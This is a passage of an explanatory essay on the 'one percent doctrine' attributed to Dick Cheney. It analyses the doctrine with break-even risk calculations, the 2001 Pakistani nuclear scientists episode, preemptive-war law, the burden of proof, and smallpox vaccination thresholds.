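# The one percent doctrine: treating a small chance of catastrophic attack as a certainty

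## What the rule says and how it differs from weighing probabilities

The one percent doctrine is a rule for responding to the threat of catastrophic terrorism that the American journalist Ron Suskind attributes to Dick Cheney, US vice president from 2001 to 2009. Suskind (2006) named it in *The One Percent Doctrine*, a book on the government's pursuit of its enemies after the September 11, 2001 attacks. By his account, Cheney learned at a White House briefing that November that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met the leaders of al-Qaeda, the Islamist network behind the attacks. Cheney replied that if there was a one percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The rule was never an official text, and the public knows it from Suskind's account of a private meeting. In Democracy Now!'s *The One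 Percent Doctrine*, Suskind claimed more than a hundred sources for the book but would not discuss who they were.

Printed versions of the remark show trivial differences. The wording above matches the passage that Suskind reads aloud from page 62 of his book in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Petzold (2006), in *Summer Reading*, cites the same page but has "in our response", and Judis (2006), in *Panic Attack*, omits an article. South China Morning Post's *One Percent Doctrine* and Commonweal leave out more, ending the sentence at "certainty". Without its last five words, the remark sounds like an instruction about what to believe, although the full sentence concerns only what to do.

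Cheney was speaking of one group of scientists and one kind of weapon. Suskind read the remark as a general rule covering any one percent chance of terrorists getting a weapon of mass destruction (a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon), and this version is the one known as the one percent doctrine. He states it in a passage that Consortium News quotes from the same page of the book, and when he retold the story on Democracy Now! he attributed this wider version to Cheney. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) extends the rule further, to any terrorist event.

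The doctrine has three parts. First, it applies once a threat has a one percent chance of being real. This is a very low bar, and by Suskind's account Cheney went on to dismiss the search for a preponderance of evidence, the standard of American civil courts, which means roughly "more likely than not". Second, officials choose the response they would choose if they were sure of the threat. Third, intelligence officers may go on estimating how likely the threat is, but their estimate no longer affects what the government does. Suskind considers this third part the most important, and in The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* he describes the result as a threshold of mere suspicion for the use of American power.

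The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books, described the doctrine as a change to a conditional rule. Governments ordinarily reason that if X has happened, they must do Y, and they try to find out whether X has happened or how probable it is. Under the doctrine, the smallest significant chance of X is enough reason to do Y. An official can follow the doctrine while accurately estimating the chance of X at one percent, but he then acts as if X were certain.

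### The ordinary test

The usual alternative starts from expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people and has a one percent chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500,000, or 5,000 deaths a year. In almost every year the toll would be zero, and very occasionally it would be 500,000. The average over many such years is 5,000, which can be compared with the cost of acting against the threat.

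Responding to a threat takes money and effort that could have gone elsewhere, and the response can also do damage. Risk analysts call the danger a response is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger the response creates or increases a "countervailing risk". Stern and Wiener give the example of arming airline pilots against hijackers, which brings a risk of accidents in flight and of stolen guns. Bombing a terrorist camp can kill people who live next to it.

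Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it is, *e* the share of that loss which the response would prevent, *C* the cost of the response and *H* the harm it causes. If the government does nothing, it faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If it acts, the expected loss from the threat falls to *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*, but the government also takes on *C* and *H*, and it takes them on whether or not the threat is real. Acting is the better choice when the second total is smaller than the first, which reduces to:

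*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *H*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the break-even probability, the chance above which the response does more good than harm:

*p* > (*C* + *H*) / (*e* × *L*)

If *H* is uncertain, it stands for the expected harm. All the terms have to be in the same unit. Deaths work for most purposes, and the analyst can convert money into deaths at any rate they are willing to defend. Stern and Wiener, in comparing other researchers' estimates for the Iraq war, use 6.5 million dollars for an American life. At that rate, a response that killed nobody and wholly prevented the attack in their example would be worth spending up to 32.5 billion dollars a year on. Their own framework includes a term for ancillary benefits, since a stock of vaccines or a better emergency plan also helps in a natural epidemic. These benefits go on the left-hand side and lower the break-even point.

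A false positive is acting on a threat that is not real, and a false negative is failing to act on one that is. A false positive incurs *C* + *H* without any benefit, and a false negative forgoes a saving of *e* × *L*. The break-even probability is *C* + *H* divided by *e* × *L*. Stern and Wiener observe that measures that make false negatives rarer generally make false positives more common, so no policy eliminates both. They also conclude that whether the threat turns out to be real does not settle whether action was right, a point public debate tends to miss. The response to a real threat may do more damage than it prevents, and a large enough uncertain loss can justify a precaution even if the threat proves unreal, provided *C* + *H* is small enough.

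One objection to the break-even calculation is that nobody knows *p* for a secret weapons programme. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where no one can attach a probability to an outcome. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* accepts that such uncertainty is real, but warns that eliminating the worst case is a poor guide when doing so imposes high risks and costs or creates uncertain risks of its own. To use the break-even calculation, officials need only judge whether *p* is above or below the break-even point, which is often feasible when that point is 0.1 percent or 80 percent, but hard when it is close to their best guess.

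### Where the doctrine gives a different answer

In Stern and Wiener's example, the attack would kill 500,000 people. Assume for simplicity that the response always works (*e* = 1) and does no harm except the deaths it causes. A response that kills 500 people breaks even when the probability of attack is 500 / 500,000, or 0.1 percent. If the true probability is one percent, that response prevents 5,000 deaths on average and causes 500. A response that kills 20,000 people breaks even at four percent, so at a true probability of one percent it causes 15,000 more deaths on average than it prevents.

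Under the doctrine both responses pass. Treating the attack as certain removes *p* from the test, leaving *e* × *L* > *C* + *H*. The threat now counts for 500,000 deaths instead of 5,000, and any fully effective response that kills fewer people than the attack would looks worthwhile. If the true probability is one percent, the doctrine and the ordinary test both approve responses that kill fewer than 5,000 people and both reject those that kill more than 500,000. Between those limits, following the doctrine does net harm. Both limits are lower for less effective responses, falling to 2,500 and 250,000 for one that prevents only half the loss.

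A defender of the doctrine could reply that a single attack that kills half a million people is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over time. Stern and Wiener suggest that a catastrophe premium may be in order, and they allow that a one percent chance of such an attack might weigh more heavily than even 50,000 separate deaths. Since the expected toll is 5,000, that is a premium of ten. Applied to the threat alone, it would lower the break-even probability for the deadlier response from four percent to 0.4 percent, so a one percent chance of attack would justify the response. But 20,000 deaths in a war are also a mass disaster, and if the same premium applies to them, it cancels out and the response is still not justified. Even a premium applied only to the threat would have to reach one hundred to match the doctrine's treatment of a one percent chance as a certainty.

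The substitution as a whole is one-sided in the same way, because it raises the probability of the target risk to certainty and leaves the risks of responding unchanged. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose book Waldron was reviewing, faults the doctrine for taking too little account of the response's possible downsides. Officials who applied the substitution to both kinds of risk would soon be stuck. A military strike may itself carry a one percent chance of setting off a catastrophe, through retaliation or the collapse of a state with dangerous weapons, and they would have to treat that catastrophe as certain too.

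Separating the response from analysis also removes the reason to investigate a threat, because only a finding of near-certain innocence could change the response. Petzold, a writer on computing, makes this point in his review, saying that once a hunch has met the test, further research is superfluous. Suppose inspectors could establish quickly and cheaply whether the threat was real. A government that waited for their answer, and acted only if it was yes, would run a one percent chance of causing 20,000 deaths. That is 200 expected deaths, against 5,000 averted, whereas acting immediately would cause more deaths than it averted. Even if the delay allowed half of all such attacks to go ahead, the government would still avert 2,500 expected deaths while causing at most 200.

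The one percent threshold also creates a jump. If an attack would kill 500,000 people, the expected loss is 4,500 deaths at a probability of 0.9 percent and 5,000 at one percent. But a government that weighs risks in the ordinary way below the threshold and follows the doctrine at or above it would plan for 4,500 deaths in the first case and 500,000 in the second. Intelligence estimates are probably too imprecise to tell the two cases apart, so a decision about war could depend on a rounding error or on the wishes of whoever does the rounding.

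Cheney did not specify a time period for the one percent chance. A threat with a 0.2 percent chance of materialising each year stays below one percent in every annual review, yet its chance over ten years is about two percent. He was also referring to the chance that some scientists were helping al-Qaeda, whereas the one percent in Stern and Wiener's example is the chance of mass death within a year. Many things could prevent such help from leading to an attack. If, purely for illustration, one such effort in ten ended in an attack, a one percent chance of help would mean a 0.1 percent chance of attack and an expected loss of 500 deaths, a tenth of the earlier figure.

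Governments face many threats at once, and Paulos (2006), a mathematician's column in the series *Who's Counting*, remarks that a huge number of them could be taken to meet the one percent bar. If a government faces a hundred independent threats, each with a true probability of one percent, on average one is real, and there is about a 37 percent chance that none is. A government following the doctrine responds to all hundred as if they were certain. If each response kills 20,000 people, it causes two million deaths to avert, on average, one attack that would have killed 500,000. Because it treats every threat as certain, it calculates that it is averting a hundred attacks and 50 million deaths.

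Whether the policy is justified still depends on the size of *C* + *H*, not on the number of false alarms. If each of the hundred responses killed 500 people, they would cause 50,000 deaths and avert 500,000 on average. The government would then be right to respond every time, even knowing that about ninety-nine of the responses would probably be unnecessary.

The doctrine treats a threat at one percent and a threat at sixty percent as equally certain, so it offers no help in deciding which should get the troops, the money or the president's attention. The Washington Monthly noted that the Bush administration plainly had not reacted to every one percent threat in this way. No government could, so the choice among threats must come from outside the rule. The doctrine reflects a familiar human tendency called probability neglect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected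 Probabilities* describes how people facing a dreadful possibility may value its removal nearly equally even when one version of it is twenty or more times as likely as another. The doctrine makes this tendency a formal procedure, and the probabilities it treats as equal can differ by a factor of up to a hundred.

### What the doctrine gets right

Suskind reports that Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event", a phrase that combines the two quantities that make up an expected loss. Cheney was right that a low probability does not cancel a high impact. Stern and Wiener write that a government should not dismiss a danger that could do severe harm merely because it is unlikely. An official who ignores a one percent chance of half a million deaths because it will probably not happen is treating one percent as zero, an error similar to the doctrine's treating it as one hundred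 percent. Requiring proof before acting is not sensible either. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that people buy smoke alarms and insurance for accidents they are unlikely to have, and Paulos grants that doctors routinely vaccinate against diseases their patients have much less than a one percent chance of catching.

One percent is too high a threshold for many responses. An investigation into the scientists that costs 32.5 million dollars, the equivalent of five deaths at the rate above, and has a one in ten chance of stopping the attack would break even when the chance of an attack is 5 / 50,000, or one in ten thousand. A government that waited for a one percent chance before ordering it would be using a threshold a hundred times too high. For the response that kills 20,000, one percent is four times too low. The doctrine applies the same threshold to every response, although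 the right threshold varies between them.

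## From a private remark to official strategy, 2001–2002

Cheney made the remark when officials had reason to distrust their own sense of what was likely. On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a CIA veteran who led the government's search for al-Qaeda WMD after the attacks, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that analysts judging such a plot by the usual standards might well have concluded that it would never happen. Within weeks of the attacks, letters containing anthrax spores reached newsrooms and the offices of two senators, and five people died. According to Peter Bergen's article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the FBI concluded years later that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading American biological weapons researcher. In October 2001, however, a second al-Qaeda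 attack seemed a plausible explanation.

Reports about nuclear scientists reached Washington in the same weeks. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former director for nuclear power at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, and Chaudhri Abdul Majeed, a prominent nuclear engineer, had retired and founded Ummah Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), an organisation active in Taliban-ruled Afghanistan. According to *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002), Pakistani authorities detained both men for questioning on October 23, 2001, at American request. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Nuclear Expert Recalls Detention*, Majeed insisted that UTN's activities were entirely benign. George Tenet, then CIA director, complains in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), that the Pakistani interrogators treated UTN's officials with deference. Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire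 N-bomb* reproduces the passage.

The case changed when a Western intelligence service, which Tenet does not identify, told the CIA that Mahmood and Majeed had sat around a campfire with al-Qaeda's leaders and discussed how to build a nuclear device. On November 8 Osama bin Laden, the head of al-Qaeda, told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that he already had chemical and nuclear weapons and held them as a deterrent. He would not say where he got them.

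### The November briefing and the response in Pakistan

Tenet took the campfire report to the White House Situation Room. Cheney was there with National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice, a CIA briefer and members of the National Security Council staff. According to Suskind, Cheney was silent for a moment, then said, almost to himself, that he was not sure how to engage a threat of this kind. He followed this with the remark about one percent, which sounds like thinking aloud. Suskind supplied the label "Cheney Doctrine" and the judgment that the remark would guide the administration for years.

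Tenet flew to Pakistan at the start of December. Newspapers described the visit mainly as part of the hunt for bin Laden, and Dawn's *CIA seeks help to track down Osama* lists American requests for information about the caves of Tora Bora and help in closing the exits. By Tenet's account, he had also come about the scientists. He pressed Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, who doubted that men hiding in caves could build a nuclear weapon. Investigators questioned the scientists again, and Mahmood failed polygraph tests about his meetings with al-Qaeda's leaders. On December 20 President George W. Bush announced a freeze on UTN's assets. Bush also told the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, about UTN and asked whether Russia could account for all its nuclear material. The Washington Times (2007) took Putin's carefully worded answer as an admission that it could not.

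These steps took few resources and killed nobody, and most would have passed the ordinary test at a probability far below one percent. The episode that gave the doctrine its name therefore did not require the doctrine. The suspects were Pakistani scientists, but the United States did not attack Pakistan, which kept custody of them. The war in Afghanistan, which destroyed al-Qaeda's havens, had begun on October 7 as a response to the September attacks.

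### What the scientists gave al-Qaeda

Accounts of when Mahmood met bin Laden differ. Bergen places two meetings in the weeks before September 11, while Mahmood's son, in an Associated Press story summarised in Daily Alert's *Bin Laden Sought Help Making Nuclear Bomb* (2003), said they met in 2000 and as late as July 2001. The accounts agree more closely on what the meetings were about. The son said al-Qaeda wanted someone who could train its people and obtain enriched material for its weapons. Bergen reports that Mahmood told bin Laden about the infrastructure a nuclear weapons programme needs, and finds no evidence that al-Qaeda's nuclear effort ever went beyond the talking stage.

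Reporters and soldiers later found some of al-Qaeda's papers in Afghanistan. The Nautilus Institute's *Al Qaeda's Nuclear Program* concludes from them that the group was highly determined to get nuclear weapons, but it cautions that al-Qaeda had burned or removed other documents before its enemies arrived. The obstacle was getting enough material. The simplest bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and all the thefts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded between 1993 and 2006 came to just under eight. Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, examined the evidence in 2002 and thought it virtually impossible that al-Qaeda had acquired a nuclear weapon. US government analysts reached the same view that year. Bergen also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had 300 scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars but failed to buy nuclear material in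 Russia. It settled for a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway that killed about a dozen people.

Mowatt-Larssen, who saw more of the secret evidence than Bergen did, takes the threat more seriously. He describes a patient effort, run by al-Qaeda's leaders, to steal or build a nuclear device, and a parallel anthrax project that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran personally. He thinks there may have been no attack because the war in Afghanistan disrupted these programmes, but concedes that al-Qaeda's talk may have been sabre-rattling or deception. In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability of an al-Qaeda WMD attack within two years, and none came. Mowatt-Larssen had been responsible for stopping such an attack, so he has an interest in believing that the threat was real. But the burned papers show that outsiders who see no evidence of progress are judging from an incomplete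 record.

Neither account supports the view that an imminent nuclear attack was nearly certain. But the event Cheney named, Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda develop a bomb, did happen in a loose sense, because Mahmood gave advice. A rule triggered by "help" would have applied even though the conversations left al-Qaeda without uranium, a laboratory or a working design.

### How reliable Suskind's account is

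Suskind would not name his sources, and reviewers suspected that Tenet was one of them. Commonweal's reviewer joked that Tenet was the hero because he was telling the story, and Publishers Weekly noted that he comes across as a tragic fall guy. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer, in *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?*, found the book's inside scenes plausible but almost without attribution, and thought Suskind judged the people who had given him access more gently. Officials also disputed parts of the book when it appeared. The most contested was its account of a cancelled al-Qaeda plan to release cyanide gas in the New York subway, which Time printed as *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*. Some doubted that the plan had been as advanced as Suskind wrote.

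A CIA source would have had a motive to make Cheney look reckless. The Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA chief Tenet rebounds against White House on Iraq war* (2007) reported that by April 2007 Tenet was accusing the White House of making him a scapegoat for the Iraq war, and that he blamed Cheney and Rice in particular for ruining his reputation.

Tenet's memoir, published that spring, is the best check on the story because he was in the room. In his account of the same briefing, Cheney asked a CIA weapons analyst whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, and the analyst said it probably did not but he could not guarantee that. Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance that it did, they had to pursue it as if it were true. Tenet thinks people have since misinterpreted the remark. In his view, Cheney did not mean that officials should ignore contrary evidence or handle every threat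 to national security this way. Tenet also thinks Cheney was right that conventional risk assessment did not suit terrorists with WMD.

By then Tenet had good reason to let the damaging reading of Cheney's remark stand, but he defended Cheney instead. He was also willing to contradict Suskind. In a statement quoted in Emptywheel's *Tenet and the "Creamy White House Stationery"*, he rejected Suskind's later claim about an Iraqi informant. Tenet's confirmation therefore makes it very likely that Cheney said something about one percent at that meeting.

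Tenet's account is much weaker evidence for the exact words. He was writing after Suskind's book had made the sentence famous, and his memory for such moments was poor. In 2004 the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Tenet had called the case on Iraq's weapons a "slam dunk". According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Tenet first questioned the quotation, then admitted to it in a 2005 speech, calling it "the two dumbest words I ever said", and in his memoir complained that others had taken it out of context.

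In Tenet's version, to "pursue" a one percent lead as if it were true is to investigate it thoroughly, which the ordinary test would also support. In Suskind's version, the lead is treated as a certainty "in terms of our response," which could justify a war. Suskind also has Cheney dismissing the need for a preponderance of evidence, which Tenet's version does not include. A participant has therefore confirmed the milder rule, while the stronger one depends on Suskind and his unnamed sources. The public documents of 2002 are better evidence of whether either rule governed policy than anyone's memory of a meeting.

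### Deterrence and the National Security Strategy

During the Cold War, the United States relied on containment, or stopping the Soviet Union from extending its influence, and on deterrence, or threatening retaliation so severe that the enemy would not attack. Deterrence works on enemies who can be found and have something to lose. On June 1, 2002, Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that the promise of massive retaliation meant nothing against terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long," he said, and he asked Americans to be ready for preemptive action.

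The argument is strong for a suicide bomber, who does not fear death, and for a group with no territory to bomb. Stern and Wiener accept most of it, though they suggest that such attackers may fear other things, such as disgrace or exclusion from heaven. The argument is weaker for the people whom a terrorist group needs for a nuclear weapon. Mahmood and Majeed, for example, had homes and reputations in Pakistan, where the police could reach them.

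Bush extended the argument to states. At West Point he said that containment could not work when unbalanced dictators might secretly give WMD to terrorists. The argument depends heavily on this step, because a state, unlike a terrorist group, has territory and a government to lose. Bergen argues that rulers do not hand their most valuable weapons to organisations they do not control, and that a nuclear explosion leaves traces from which investigators could probably identify the supplier, who would then face retaliation. If he is right, the threat of retaliation still protects against terrorists by deterring their suppliers. The administration's argument required rulers to be either irrational or confident of escaping detection, and the administration offered more assertion than evidence for both.

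In September 2002 the administration made the policy official in the National Security Strategy, which US law requires the president to send to Congress. The strategy stated that the United States could not let its enemies strike first. It promised anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack", on the grounds that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction.

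The Strategy is similar in spirit to the remark, but the two are different rules. The Strategy gives no probability. The uncertainty it sets aside is about when and where an enemy will attack, which is narrower than uncertainty about whether the enemy has a weapon at all. Police face this narrower kind when they know that a gang is planning a robbery but not which bank it has chosen. In practice the administration did not separate the two kinds, and Stern and Wiener describe the Strategy as a plan for attacking enemies whose capacities and intentions are uncertain.

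The sentence about greater threats is also compatible with weighing expected loss, since a larger possible harm does justify action at a lower probability. Bush's officials added that the United States would not use force in every case, would weigh the consequences of its actions, and would build better intelligence to support preemptive options. Someone who followed the one percent doctrine would not need that better intelligence. The Strategy does not state how probable a threat must be to justify action, or who decides, so an administration could apply it cautiously or exactly as the one percent doctrine would require.

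Suskind believed that the November remark led to policies of this kind. Rice is a possible link, since she attended the briefing and her staff was responsible for the Strategy. But officials who had lived through September 11 could have arrived at the same ideas without Cheney's remark. As Stern and Wiener point out, earlier US governments had taken selective military and covert action against uncertain threats. In their view, the change was that the US had made such action its official strategy and had shown it would topple other governments to carry it out.

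### Preemptive and preventive war in law

A preemptive war is an attack on an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive war is an attack on one who might become dangerous later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. No Iraqi attack was under way or close, so the raid was preventive, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. The Bush administration used the word "preemptive" for both kinds of war. Judis objects that what Bush called preemption was prevention, because he proposed to act on what an enemy might conceivably do.

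The classic legal test for striking first comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In December 1837 a force from British Canada crossed the Niagara River, seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used also had to be proportionate. Britain accepted the standard but maintained that it had met it. Under the *Caroline* test, a state may strike first only at the last moment and when it has no alternative.

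The UN Charter of 1945 appears stricter. Article 2(4) forbids the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take the second phrase literally and say that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think that "inherent" preserved the older customary right, so a state may still act against an attack that meets Webster's test. Neither reading permits a war to prevent an attack that might come in five years. The Charter leaves that decision to the Security Council, which may authorise force against a threat to the peace before anyone has been attacked.

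Bush's officials argued in the Strategy that the definition of an imminent threat had to change. Lawyers had traditionally looked for visible signs such as armies massing at a border, and terrorists with a smuggled weapon would give none. This is the administration's best argument, because the last moment to stop a hidden bomb may pass unnoticed, and a rule that permits action only at that moment may never permit it. But if secrecy can stand in for signs of attack, a government can call any hostile state with a suspected weapons programme an imminent threat, and the requirement of imminence no longer limits when it may use force.

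In 2003 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, appointed a High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which addressed the question in *A More Secure World* (2004). The panel accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. For threats that are not imminent, it held that a government with good arguments and good evidence for preventive force should put them to the Security Council. If the Council refused, the panel reasoned, there would by definition still be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment, and the government could return to the military option later. The panel declined to rewrite Article 51, arguing that allowing one state to act this way meant allowing all of them to. Judis had the same worry, and imagined India and Pakistan each adopting the American rule against the other.

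The panel's claim about time holds for a reactor under construction, which can be watched for years. It is weaker for a smuggled bomb, because a government may not know whether the threat is imminent. Any of the Council's five permanent members can also veto action, so a well-founded case may fail because one of them is protecting an ally. But a government that has to persuade others must at least show them its evidence. The panel also asked the Council to consider, before authorising any war, whether action was likely to have worse consequences than inaction.

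### The burden of proof

A state that claims self-defence has traditionally had to show that its enemy was attacking or about to attack. Stern and Wiener argue that the Bush administration reversed this burden, so that states it called "rogue" had to show that they harboured neither WMD nor terrorists, or risk attack. Their main example is Iraq. In December 2002 Ari Fleischer, the White House press secretary, said the burden of proof lay with Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler. After Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the American case to the Security Council in February 2003, Canada's foreign minister, Bill Graham, said the speech amounted to a transfer of the burden from the United States to Saddam. Supporters of strict environmental regulation also shift the burden of proof when they ask a manufacturer to show that a product is safe.

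Reversing the burden of proof had some legal basis in Iraq's case. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and give them up under international supervision, and Iraq had repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. Madeleine Albright, secretary of state under the previous president, also said the burden was on Iraq. But the Strategy's reasoning extends to states under no such order, which have never accepted a duty to prove their innocence.

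A state that has weapons can meet the burden of proof by producing them, as Libya came close to doing when it gave up its nuclear programme and surrendered centrifuge parts to the United States. A state that has none can only open its sites and files to inspection, and an accuser can always reply that the weapons are somewhere else. Judis compares this with René Descartes asking how he could know that he was not dreaming. One can always ask whether a friendly state is secretly an enemy, and the question cannot be settled if only ironclad proof will do.

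Inspections can lower the probability that a state has hidden weapons, but the required threshold determines whether they can ever lower it enough. If the probability starts at 50 percent and a round of inspections would find existing weapons half the time, then out of a hundred such states, fifty are armed and inspectors catch twenty-five of them. That leaves twenty-five armed states among the seventy-five with clean reports, so a clean report lowers the probability to about 33 percent. Six clean rounds lower it to about 1.5 percent, and a seventh takes it below one. If inspectors would find the weapons nine times in ten, the probability falls to 9 percent after one clean round and just under one percent after two. These figures are generous because they assume that each round is an independent test, and inspectors who have missed a well-hidden bunker once will probably miss it again.

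One clean round of the better inspections would be enough for a government with a break-even probability of 20 percent to decide against acting, but a government that applied the one percent doctrine would still treat the weapons as certain. If its analysts also took each clean report as a sign of skilful concealment, they would lower their estimate of what inspectors can find, and each further inspection would reassure them less. Mowatt-Larssen warns against the opposite mistake, treating an absence of information as an absence of threat. Analysts can avoid both mistakes by estimating, before inspections begin, how likely inspectors are to find weapons that exist, and keeping to that estimate if the inspectors find nothing.

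South Africa did meet the burden of proof. In 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The IAEA then checked the account against production records, interviews and site visits. South Africa had volunteered the information, kept much of the paperwork and given inspectors wide access. A government that had destroyed its weapons secretly, or that wanted its neighbours to keep fearing them, could not have offered the same proof.

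## Smallpox vaccination: a case where the threshold was calculated, 2002–2003

In 2002 the administration also had to decide how to protect Americans from a smallpox attack. The disease had killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it before a worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated it, which the World Health Organization declared in 1980. Officially, only two repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still kept the virus. After September 11 and the anthrax letters, officials worried that a hostile government or a terrorist group might have it too. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in the 1970s, so the population had little immunity.

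The obvious defense, vaccinating everyone before an attack, was dangerous because the vaccine contains live vaccinia, a milder relative of smallpox. Vaccinia can cause severe illness in people with eczema or weak immune systems and can spread from a vaccinated person to others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Access to Smallpox Vaccine Is Urged*, scientists working from 1960s data expected that every million vaccinations would cause about 900 complications such as rash and fever, about 15 cases of encephalitis or other life-threatening illness, and one or two deaths. Those data predate HIV and modern transplant surgery, so the toll could have been higher.

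Officials could keep the vaccine in storage until smallpox appeared, then isolate the patients and vaccinate the people around them, a method called ring vaccination. It can work because the vaccine still protects people who get it within a few days of exposure. Before any outbreak, a more cautious government could also vaccinate the doctors, nurses and investigators who would meet the first patients, and an even more cautious one could vaccinate the whole public. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning*, which argued for offering the vaccine to everyone, accepted that vaccinating the entire population could kill 300 people. Supporters of offering it to everyone thought people should decide for themselves and not have to rely on the government to deliver vaccine in a crisis. The weakness in their argument is that a volunteer can pass the vaccine virus to someone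 who never agreed to the risk.

### The deaths on each side

Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, calculated how likely an attack would have to be before vaccinating in advance saved lives. They simulated outbreaks with a stochastic model, in which chance partly decides how an outbreak unfolds, and based its settings on European and North American outbreaks since the Second World War. Their scenarios run from a release of the virus from a laboratory to a large attack on an airport. For each one, they estimated the deaths if the authorities waited for an attack, then isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts. They compared the lives that earlier vaccination would save with the deaths the vaccine would cause. Vaccinating health workers nationwide would cause 25 deaths, and vaccinating the public as well would raise the total to 482.

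| Scenario | Deaths without prior vaccination | Break-even probability, health workers | Break-even probability, adding the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory release | 7 | none: vaccine kills more | none: vaccine kills more |
| Infected person spreads the virus | 19 | none: vaccine kills more | none: vaccine kills more |
| Attack on a building | 300 | 22% | none: vaccine kills more |
| Low-impact airport attack | 2,735 | at least 0.9% | at least 17% |
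| High-impact airport attack | 54,729 | 0.2% | at least 1.1% |

Bozzette and colleagues give the thresholds of 22 and 0.2 percent. The other entries are the vaccine deaths divided by the deaths left to prevent. This assumes that vaccination would prevent all of those deaths, so the true thresholds are higher. For the public, Bozzette and colleagues say only that the probability would have to be "much higher" than for health workers.

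The 0.2 percent threshold follows from the break-even formula, which divides the harm of a response by the loss it would prevent. Leaving money out, the harm of vaccinating health workers is 25 deaths, so a threshold of 0.002 implies that it would save about 25 / 0.002, or 12,500, of the 54,729 people who would otherwise die. That leaves about 42,200 deaths. Vaccinating the public as well would cause 457 deaths, so even if it prevented all the remaining deaths from an attack, its threshold would be 457 / 42,200, or 1.1 percent.

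Vaccinating health workers saves more lives per vaccine death than vaccinating the public, because smallpox patients go to hospitals. If the attack came, vaccination would have saved about 500 lives for each vaccine death among health workers, against at most 92 for each death among the public. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* considers an individual's risk from an attack that causes 1,000 cases before anyone detects it. Even if the attack is certain, the chance of being among those first cases, averaged over 280 million Americans, is about 3.6 in a million, while the chance of a life-threatening reaction to the vaccine was about 15 in a million. For a resident of a city of nine million that is sure to be the target, the chance of being an early case rises to 111 in a million, which makes vaccination look much better.

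Bozzette and colleagues did not test Cheney's rule, but their figures can be used to do so. If the chance of a high-impact airport attack is exactly one percent, vaccinating health workers saves 125 lives on average and causes 25 deaths. Extending vaccination to the public saves at most another 422 lives and causes another 457 deaths, so it does net harm. An official who treated the attack as certain would weigh up to 42,200 lives saved against 457 deaths and vaccinate everyone. At a probability of half a percent, below the doctrine's threshold, vaccinating health workers would still save about 62 lives and cause 25 deaths. If the one percent chance were of an attack on a building, vaccinating them would save about one life and cause 25 deaths, but an official following the doctrine would still do it, because 114 lives would be saved if the attack were certain.

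Other researchers disagreed about the outbreaks themselves. Science News' *Vaccine for All?* reported on a mathematical model that supported mass vaccination, and William Bicknell, a public health specialist who supported offering the vaccine to the public, called the argument for it "extremely compelling". Bozzette and colleagues found that vaccinating the public in an attacked region straight after an attack would add little if the authorities isolated patients effectively. If isolation failed, more people would die and every threshold in the table would fall.

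### Cheney's position and Bush's plan

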